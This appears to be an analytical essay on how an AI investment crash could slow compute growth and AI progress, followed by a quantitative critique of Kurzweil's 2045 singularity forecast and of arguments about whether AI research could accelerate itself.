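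Some officials and analysts are less worried. Atsi Sheth, a senior analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, points out that the hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to increase what the economy can produce in the long run, despite possible setbacks. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, thinks some turmoil is likely even if the benefits eventually arrive, because investors expect them too soon.

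### The telecoms build-out of the late 1990s

Telecoms companies in the late 1990s also borrowed heavily to build for demand they expected later. They invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996. Annual investment peaked at a little over 1% of GDP. Furman estimates that data centres and their equipment already take about 2.5%. According to 凤凰网, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would exceed the build-outs of the railways, the power grid and the internet.

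The telecoms boom had circular deals too. In 1998 Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that bought its products. In all, Lucent promised its customers about $8 billion in financing. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to provide more money. Lucent lost a customer and much of what it had lent, just as the chipmaker in the earlier example lost its investment.

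Telecoms companies also misjudged demand. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by almost 2,000 and the second by eight. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send far more data through each fibre. By the early 2000s companies were using perhaps 5% of the fibre they had laid. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002, after an accounting fraud, was then the largest in American history.

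AI differs most from the fibre boom in current demand. Cloud companies have customers waiting for computing capacity, whereas most of the fibre had no immediate use. This could change if better algorithms let each chip do much more work and demand did not keep up, as happened with fibre. The largest buyers are also much stronger financially today. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have profitable businesses apart from AI, while many telecoms newcomers had never made a profit. CoreWeave and OpenAI are more like those newcomers because they depend on outside money.

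In another respect AI investors are more exposed, because chips lose value faster than fibre. In the earlier example of a $500 billion investment, $300 billion went on chips that last five years and $200 billion on buildings that last twenty. If both lose value evenly, after five years the chips are worth nothing and the buildings are worth $150 billion, which is 30% of the total investment. A cable that lasts 25 years would keep 80% of its value over the same period.

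## What a loss of funding would do to AI progress

A financial crash would slow AI mainly by slowing the growth of compute. Investors' money pays for chips and data centres, which AI companies use to train larger models, test new methods and serve customers. Existing models would keep working without new money, but better ones would take longer to arrive. The length of the delay would depend largely on whether researchers could keep improving algorithms without much more compute.

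### From money to ability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in a consistent way. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, about 2.8 times as long. The pattern held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range of compute, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

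Better algorithms let a company get the same ability from less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. But researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs take a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which leaves most of it for experiments.

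They describe algorithmic progress with a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A measures how good the algorithms are, and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If compute starts taking twice as long to double, the quality of the algorithms and the time horizon will also take twice as long to double.

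This version leaves out the researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute's growth rate slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A company that had lost its investors would probably also hire fewer people, so the simpler version may be closer to what a crash would do. AI now does some of the research too, and running it takes compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

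### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 4.6-fold growth in that capacity, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing power over the same year. Newer chips often improve more at running AI models than their gains in raw speed suggest.

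Leading companies' use of compute has also grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. But a company's compute can keep growing faster than the world's supply only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year through 2027. At that rate, a company with a fifth of the world's AI compute would have all of it within four years.

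These figures are also a problem for the theory that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, yet time horizons began doubling about every four months instead of every seven. One likely reason is that companies moved much more of their compute into reinforcement learning. The way companies use compute can evidently matter as much as how quickly they add it, at least for a while.

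### How long a hundredfold increase would take

Suppose the compute used for AI development grows 2.5-fold a year, and a crash cuts that to 1.3-fold. A hundredfold increase would then take 17.6 years instead of 5. The time in years is ln 100 ÷ ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor.

Better algorithms shorten both times because each unit of compute achieves more. The table assumes that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year before the crash and that the target is a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which counts those improvements as extra computing power.

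| What happens to algorithms | Years without a crash | Years after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement at all | 5.0 | 17.6 |
| They improve just as fast after the crash | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Half of their growth rate depends on compute growth | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| All of their growth rate depends on compute growth | 2.1 | 7.4 |

The crash delays progress by less than a year if improving algorithms doesn't require more compute, and by more than five years if it depends on compute completely. If algorithms initially improve only 2-fold a year and that improvement depends completely on compute, the same progress takes 2.9 years without a crash and 10 years after one.

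A hundredfold increase is only a reference point, because nobody knows how much more effective compute AGI needs. The slowdown in the example is also more severe than it may look, because sales of computing power would have to fall by half. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold last year, then for every 10 units a year ago there are 26 now, 16 of them new. Growth of 1.3-fold next year would add only about 8 units. If sales instead stayed flat, the total would still rise by 62% in the first year and 38% in the second, before subtracting any chips that owners retire.

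The example also assumes that funding never recovers. If growth returned to 2.5-fold a year after three years, the hundredfold increase in compute would take 7.2 years instead of 17.6. Even if a crash stopped growth for three years, later milestones would be delayed by only about three years if growth then resumed at its old rate.

### Why the delay could be long

AI spending cannot keep multiplying much longer, with or without a crash. Educating Silicon's *The limits of dollar scaling, and four scenarios for near-future AI* (2024) calculated that if the cost of training a leading model kept rising tenfold every two years, from $100 million in 2023, training one would cost $1 trillion by 2031. Either AI would become valuable enough to justify that cost, or progress would stall, possibly for decades, until cheaper chips or a major new algorithm revived it.

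Company budgets point to the same limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, and that spending is growing 4-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years, not far below what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest this year. Those four companies and Oracle have little room to increase spending without outside money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their combined capital expenditure on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

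Larger projects also take longer to build, so investors must commit money before they see what the previous models can do. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a site of that size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts Meta's much larger Hyperion project at four to five years. Nervous investors are more likely to withdraw from a project like Hyperion than from one that will be running within months.

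If budgets stop growing, compute can increase only as fast as chips get cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in training compute. The supply of natural text to train on would also run out around 2029.

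AI research has lost much of its funding twice before, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council arguing that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain stopped supporting AI research at most universities. The American defence research agency cut its funding around the same time. The second winter began in the late 1980s, after companies found that expert systems (programs built from rules supplied by human specialists) were expensive to maintain. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

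In both winters, funders left largely because the methods had disappointed them, so the history is a better guide to what happens when AI stops improving than when investors have overpaid for methods that still work.

A new AI winter could slow progress in chips more than the earlier winters did. Ordinary computers kept improving through those winters because offices and households went on buying them, and AI researchers benefited later. Today AI spending funds much of the progress in chips. Nvidia earns nearly all its revenue from data centres, so a collapse in AI spending would leave it with much less money to design its next chips.

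### Why it could be short

Chips that companies have already bought would stay in use, though some would change owners. *The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), a forecast in a pseudonymous newsletter, predicts that some data centres will sell for well below their construction cost while AI keeps running. Lower prices would help any AI company that still had money. If rents fell by half, the same budget would rent twice as much compute, the same increase as nine months of growth at the current rate. The benefit wouldn't last, because chips wear out and somebody has to replace them.

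Trained models would also remain available. Educating Silicon argues that AI differs from the Apollo programme, after which nobody returned to the Moon, because AI is expensive to train but relatively cheap to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. People could therefore keep finding new uses for AI during a crash, even if the models had almost stopped improving.

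The richest companies could keep building without outside finance. If the five largest spenders invest roughly as much cash as their operations generate, losing access to lenders would stop that investment from growing but would not end it. Their shareholders might still insist on a cut. Some AI companies could also pay for much of their compute from sales. Anthropic already earns more than it spends on compute. OpenAI is in a weaker position because its total spending is more than twice its revenue.

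Governments might also fund AI, since they regard it as a strategic technology. In early 2024, Educating Silicon suggested that competition between great powers could multiply AI budgets by another 10 or 100. Private companies have since made much of that increase themselves. The Apollo programme cost about $280 billion in total, adjusted for inflation, and the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than two and a half times as much this year alone. Ten times their planned spending would be more than a fifth of US GDP. A government could replace some of the private money lost in a crash, but it could hardly make spending grow as fast as before.

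Demand for AI is the best reason to doubt that funding would disappear altogether. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns of a shortage of computing power if recent trends continue, especially for agents. Prices for the strongest models would rise, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. Companies that can help fill a shortage can usually find financing. But some of today's demand exists because investors cover AI companies' losses. If investors stopped, those companies would have to raise prices or cut costs, and some customers would leave.

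A company that had to fund itself from sales would probably also move compute from research to serving paying customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider such a shift made deliberately, for safety. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research into more capable AI. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect AI to be doing much of the research by then, so someone who doubts that might expect a different delay.

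### Forecasts that allow for slower investment

Several forecasts of AI progress include slower growth in compute, though none simulates a crash. The AI Futures Project expects limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment to slow the growth of the leading company's compute and staff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this slowdown moved its date for a superhuman programmer back by about a year. The delay is small partly because most progress in the model's simulations comes from software.

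Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects growth in the world's AI compute to slow from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. This slowdown would happen even if investors stayed enthusiastic. The forecast describes its figures for the years after 2028 as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work.

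A crash would therefore do less damage than a comparison with steady growth of 2.5-fold a year suggests. If annual growth declined evenly from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, compute would increase about 11-fold in the five years to the end of 2031. If a crash cut growth to 1.3-fold a year from the start, compute would increase 3.7-fold over the same period and take another four years to reach the 11-fold level. It would take more than twelve extra years to reach the level that steady 2.5-fold growth would have produced by the end of 2031.

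Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays from a milder slowdown. They applied their proportional rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay even for an AI that completes week-long tasks half the time grows from two years to seven.

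However, they assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, which now looks too slow. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they have recently, an AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by about April 2028, before most of the slowdown they modelled.

The effect of a crash on AGI depends heavily on when the crash happens. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and many of the data centres that will supply compute that year are already running or under construction. If they are right, a crash in 2028 would be too late to prevent it. If AGI is still decades away, as the surveys suggest, there is much more time for a crash to disrupt progress and for funding to recover afterwards.

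## How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil thinks financial crashes matter little in the long run. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), a Q&A about his book of that year, he argued that booms and busts often accompany real technological revolutions, as they did with railways and the Internet. He bases his date of 2045 on a longer trend, the growth in how much computing a dollar buys. By his figures, that growth continued through two world wars and the Depression.

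### The law of accelerating returns

For *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When one could improve no further, the next replaced it. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate was rising.

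Kurzweil attributes this to feedback, because people use today's tools to build better ones and a successful technology attracts more money. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to all evolution since the first cells. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Neither figure is easy to test, because "progress" has no unit. Kurzweil's date relies on computing per dollar, which does have a unit.

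### The number that fixes the year

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, one year's new hardware would perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new hardware would perform a billion times as many calculations as all human brains.

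Kurzweil thinks the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity. He sets the date at 2045 because that is when he expects the ratio to reach a billion, so a different threshold would give a different year. The table shows the dates that other ratios would give if hardware grew evenly between 2031 and 2045.

| A year's new hardware compared with all human brains | Date |
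|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2036 |
| A million times | 2040 |
| A billion times | 2045 |
| A trillion times | 2050 |

As AI Impacts points out, it is unclear why the events of the 2040s would transform human life if those of the early 2030s would not. A factor of a billion may be a sensible upper limit, because something drastic should have happened by then, but that would make 2045 the latest plausible date rather than the expected one.

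The 2045 date also requires growth to keep speeding up. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in 14 years takes 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005, it would take until about 2061. In his questions and answers, Kurzweil gives a higher figure for 2030, about a thousand brains or 10¹⁹ calculations per second for $1,000. Even from that higher start, doubling every year wouldn't reach 10²⁶ until 2053.

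### What is supposed to happen in 2045

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". By then people would have begun merging with machines, which he called a precursor to the Singularity. The Singularity would come when machines improved their own design too quickly for unenhanced people to follow.

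Kurzweil later made the merger of humans with AI the central part of his 2045 prediction. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as saying that in 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, connecting brains directly to AI will enhance human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045.

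If everyone's intelligence grew a millionfold, humanity's total would also grow a millionfold, a thousandth of the increase forecast in 2005. By the 2005 calculation, hardware would reach that level in about 2040. Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date despite changing the event and making it much smaller, which suggests that the date no longer depends on the calculation.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

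The British statistician I. J. Good described a runaway process that does not depend on the price of computing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrongly thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000, but his argument is about what would happen once it exists, not when it will be built.

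Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered its essence to be greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. Once such an intelligence drives progress, it can create still more intelligent successors in less time.

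Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate a date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If 2030 passes without it, his reasoning about the runaway could still be right. He also described how the runaway might never start. If single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believe, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times weaker than a brain. Hardware progress might then level off before machines could take over the design work.

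Kurzweil's 2005 description includes a loop like Good's, but the calculation that produces 2045 leaves it out and is based on chips and dollars. Machines might start designing their successors long before hardware reaches a billion times humanity's capacity, or they might still be poor designers when it does. Whether the loop would speed up or run into diminishing returns is a separate question.

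### Why the equations give no date

Let y be the level of technology. If it grows in proportion to itself,

dy/dt = ky,

then y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, and it has no special year. Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 ÷ k. On an ordinary graph the curve seems to shoot upwards at some point, but that point moves if the vertical scale changes. Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in *The Technium*, writing that the moment of take-off will always be "just about now".

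In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he replied that the effects of exponential growth can still change suddenly. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million transformed daily life. This is a good reply to Kelly, since a smooth curve can cross an important threshold. But Kurzweil then needs to justify where he puts the threshold, and his figure of a billion is still unexplained.

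A different equation does contain a special moment. Suppose growth is more than proportional, because better technology also raises the growth rate:

dy/dt = ky^(1+e), with e greater than zero.

Dividing both sides by y^(1+e) and integrating gives y^(−e) = y₀^(−e) − ekt. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·k·y₀^e), where y becomes infinite. With k = 0.05, e = 1 and y₀ = 1, that takes 20 years. The first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on.

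| Years from the start | Exponential (k = 0.05) | Finite-time growth (k = 0.05, e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite |

If g is today's growth rate (k·y₀^e), y becomes infinite after 1/(e·g) years. With growth of 5% a year, that takes 20 years if e is 1, 40 years if e is 0.5 and 200 years if e is 0.1. The 20-year result is close to 2045 only because of the numbers chosen. An infinity in mid-2045 requires e × g to be about 0.054, and nobody has measured e for technology as a whole accurately enough to know whether it is. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before the date it gives.

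The growth rate in Kurzweil's curve itself grows exponentially, so the curve is steeper than an ordinary exponential but still has a finite value in every year. Kurzweil acknowledges this and says only that growth will seem infinite to people as they are now.

### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis attacks the idea that exponential growth can last so long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, such as

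X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people would then see the difference. From this and three examples, including American oil production, he concludes that when a trend begins to have a serious impact on society, it has at most a 14-fold increase left.

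Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new technology to take over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also accepts that the whole series will reach a ceiling, but only after the singularity. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually forms one large S-curve, which also flattens.

Modis is surely right that growth has to stop somewhere, but his own forecasts show how hard it is to judge where. In 2012 he expected transistor counts on microprocessors to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many. He also thought American Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. Fitting an S-curve to early data can put the ceiling far too low, though an exponential can miss a ceiling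 altogether.

Modis's criticism of the historical evidence is more convincing. A central graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows turning points in history, from the Big Bang to the Internet, coming closer and closer together. Modis, who collected the data, calls them weak. One list consisted of his own guesses, another had dates he added himself, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. People also remember recent events better than distant ones. Facebook may seem like a milestone now but be forgotten in a thousand years, so the acceleration could be partly an illusion.

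The same data can be used to test extrapolation. Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change each milestone brought. Because more change also meant a shorter wait for the next milestone, this curve reached infinity in finite time. It predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. Modis warned that the result could easily be off by more than 20 years, which would allow 2045 and almost any other date this century. His S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. If the AI systems released since 2022 count as a milestone, neither curve predicted it correctly.

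### What $1,000 buys now

Kurzweil still bases his forecast on the price of computing. NZ Herald reported that in 2024 he showed an interviewer a chart with a steadily rising line to explain why the Singularity was 20 years away. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s and would do so again in 25 years. Growth at that rate would require a doubling every ten months.

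The price of computation on graphics cards, which do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, has fallen much more slowly. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080 had a list price of $699 and performed about 3 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second, or 4.3 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil had forecast 10¹⁶ for that year, over 200 times as many. In January 2025 the RTX 5080 offered 5.6 × 10¹³ for $999. Performance per dollar had grown 1.3 times in more than four years, while yearly doubling would have increased it 20 times.

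This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil because AI can use less precise arithmetic, which Nvidia has concentrated on improving. Nvidia rates the RTX 5080 at up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ of the simplest 4-bit operations per second. Even by this measure, $1,000 in 2025 bought less than a fifth of the computing power Kurzweil had forecast for 2020.

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law, which depends on shrinking transistors, would end no later than 2019. It has slowed but not ended. He also expected a new technology, possibly carbon nanotube circuits, to take over and improve faster, but none has yet replaced silicon. Chipmakers have kept progress going with specialised designs, simpler arithmetic and several chips in one package.

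Kurzweil was much closer on spending. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and spending on data centres and their equipment is already about $840 billion a year in the United States alone. Higher spending partly offsets the slower fall in prices. Nvidia's data-centre sales run at about $430 billion a year. If those customers get as much computing per dollar as buyers of the RTX 5080, a year's sales provide about 2.4 × 10²² operations per second. The table shows when yearly output, starting from that figure, would reach Kurzweil's two levels.

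| Growth in yearly output | Equal to all human brains (10²⁶) | A billion times that (10³⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, as since 2024 | about 2036 | about 2059 |
| Doubling every year | about 2039 | about 2069 |
| Doubling every two years | about 2051 | about 2111 |

These dates are rough, but at the fastest rate a tenfold error would move them by only two and a half years. At that rate, Kurzweil's first level would arrive just a few years late. But the rate depends on spending continuing to multiply, which cannot last until 2059, so his second level is likely to come later unless chips start improving much faster. On current trends, the hardware he specified in 2005 will not exist in 2045.

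### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil accepted that even enough hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, and expected that software to come mainly from studying the brain. Brain scans were getting sharper and databases of the results were doubling every year, so Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Programmers would then copy the brain's methods.

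AI Impacts objects that this shows the software is developing quickly in some sense, but not that it will be ready when the hardware is. A scanner that records twice as many neurons also may not improve scientists' understanding of what the neurons are doing. By the end of 2026, neuroscientists still had no working model of a whole human brain.

Kurzweil's second argument has lasted better. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he called work on the brain a kind of "existence proof" and said that intelligent algorithms could come from elsewhere. He also argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, because the whole human genome compresses to 30 to 100 million bytes. The genome's size does not show how to find that design, and a brain needs years of experience as well as genes. But AI developers succeeded with a fairly simple design, large neural networks that learn from data, without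 first working out how the brain functions.

This success depended heavily on compute, as Kurzweil expected, but it also shows why the amount of computation is a poor measure of intelligence. If the link that Whitfill and colleagues measured between training compute and time horizons held indefinitely, a billion times the compute would make time horizons about 10,000 times as long. That would be an enormous gain, but not a billionfold increase in intelligence.

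### His record

Kurzweil claims an 86% accuracy rate for 147 predictions made since the 1990s, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*. But IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* concludes that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to prove wrong, and that the clearest successes are often unoriginal.

For example, he forecast in *Accelerating Intelligence* that computers would "disappear", gave 2009 as the date, and said that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto people's retinas. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. If it only meant that computers would become small and common, it was right, but many people expected that.

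The forecasts in this table are specific enough to check. They are a small selection, so the proportion that came true is weak evidence of his overall record.

| Forecast | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Nearly right: Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases | 2010s | Wrong |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Wrong |
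| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Wrong |
| Table-top machines make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Not so far |
| AI reaches human level | 2029 | Open |

The last forecast deserves more credit than the others. Kurzweil had already predicted 2029 when most voters at the 2006 anniversary conference put human-level AI more than 50 years away or ruled it out. The median on Metaculus's strong question is now April 2030. His date may be a few years early, but he was closer to today's forecasts than most of the field was.

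His record on AI gives only limited support to the 2045 date, because the Singularity he now describes also requires a safe, high-capacity connection between AI and the living brain. In 2005 he expected robots the size of blood cells to provide it, using nanotechnology that would mature in the 2020s. His forecasts have been least accurate in medicine and nanotechnology. Even if AI arrived on time in 2029 and was brilliant at research, that would leave only 16 years to invent the connection, test it on people and persuade them to use it.

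## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 leaves out the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which machines design better machines. Whether such a process would keep speeding up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If a new AI does research twice as fast as the last one, but the next improvement takes three times as much research, progress slows. In 2016, half of the researchers in the first AI Impacts survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

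### The complexity brake

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might become fast enough by 2045, but thought the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

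Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that software had been improving faster than hardware. One planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but about a minute with those of 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution about 1,000-fold, and better algorithms sped it up another 43,000-fold, so the algorithms alone doubled in speed roughly every year.

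AI developers have since made great progress without understanding the brain, so the brake did not stop them in the way Allen and Greaves expected. It could still slow AI research itself as the field grows and the easy ideas run out. Kurzweil's example doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for how much more research each successive doubling took.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, gave six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). One is that a machine could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If its first improvement adds 50% of its original intelligence, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, it will never become twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, and that faster machines barely help with some problems because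 the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items.

The conclusion depends on the halving, which is only an illustration. If the improvements were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would also keep shrinking, but their total would grow without limit. The point about hard problems is weaker still, because useful systems rarely need perfect solutions. AlphaGo beat the best human players without working out every possible game of Go.

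In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that growth will keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement, until machines are far beyond people, and that nobody has shown this. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, that a process with several parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that computers need materials and energy. He adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

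That last argument depends on the choice of units. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit that would settle which measure matters. His argument about ideas is easier to test, because economists have measured how much harder ideas have become to find.

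### How much harder ideas have become to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

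Critics often treat these figures as proof that research cannot speed itself up. But an intelligence explosion would also increase the number of researchers, because each advance would let a company run more or better AI ones. What matters is whether their number grows faster than the difficulty. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms compares the two, with all research effort, R, in place of compute for experiments:

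(dS/dt) / S = c · R^a · S^(−b)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of S, the efficiency of AI software, and c sets the overall speed. As before, the exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If R stays the same, growth slows as S rises, as the critics expect. But if AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, R rises in proportion to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(a − b). That rate rises over time if a/b is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

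Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that b is 0.5.

| a/b | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 16 days |
| 1.2 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 14 years | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 25 years | 4.8 years |

The formula gives infinitely many doublings in 3.4 years if the ratio is 2, or in 15 years if it is 1.2. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so growth would have to slow before then, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

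A ratio below 1 could still allow a few years of dramatic growth. In the row for 0.8, if automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, growth would immediately become 2.5 times as fast. It would then slow, but would return to its starting rate only after software had become 10,000 times as efficient, which would take about eight years instead of 21. People living through this might find it hard to distinguish from a runaway process, though it would not be one.

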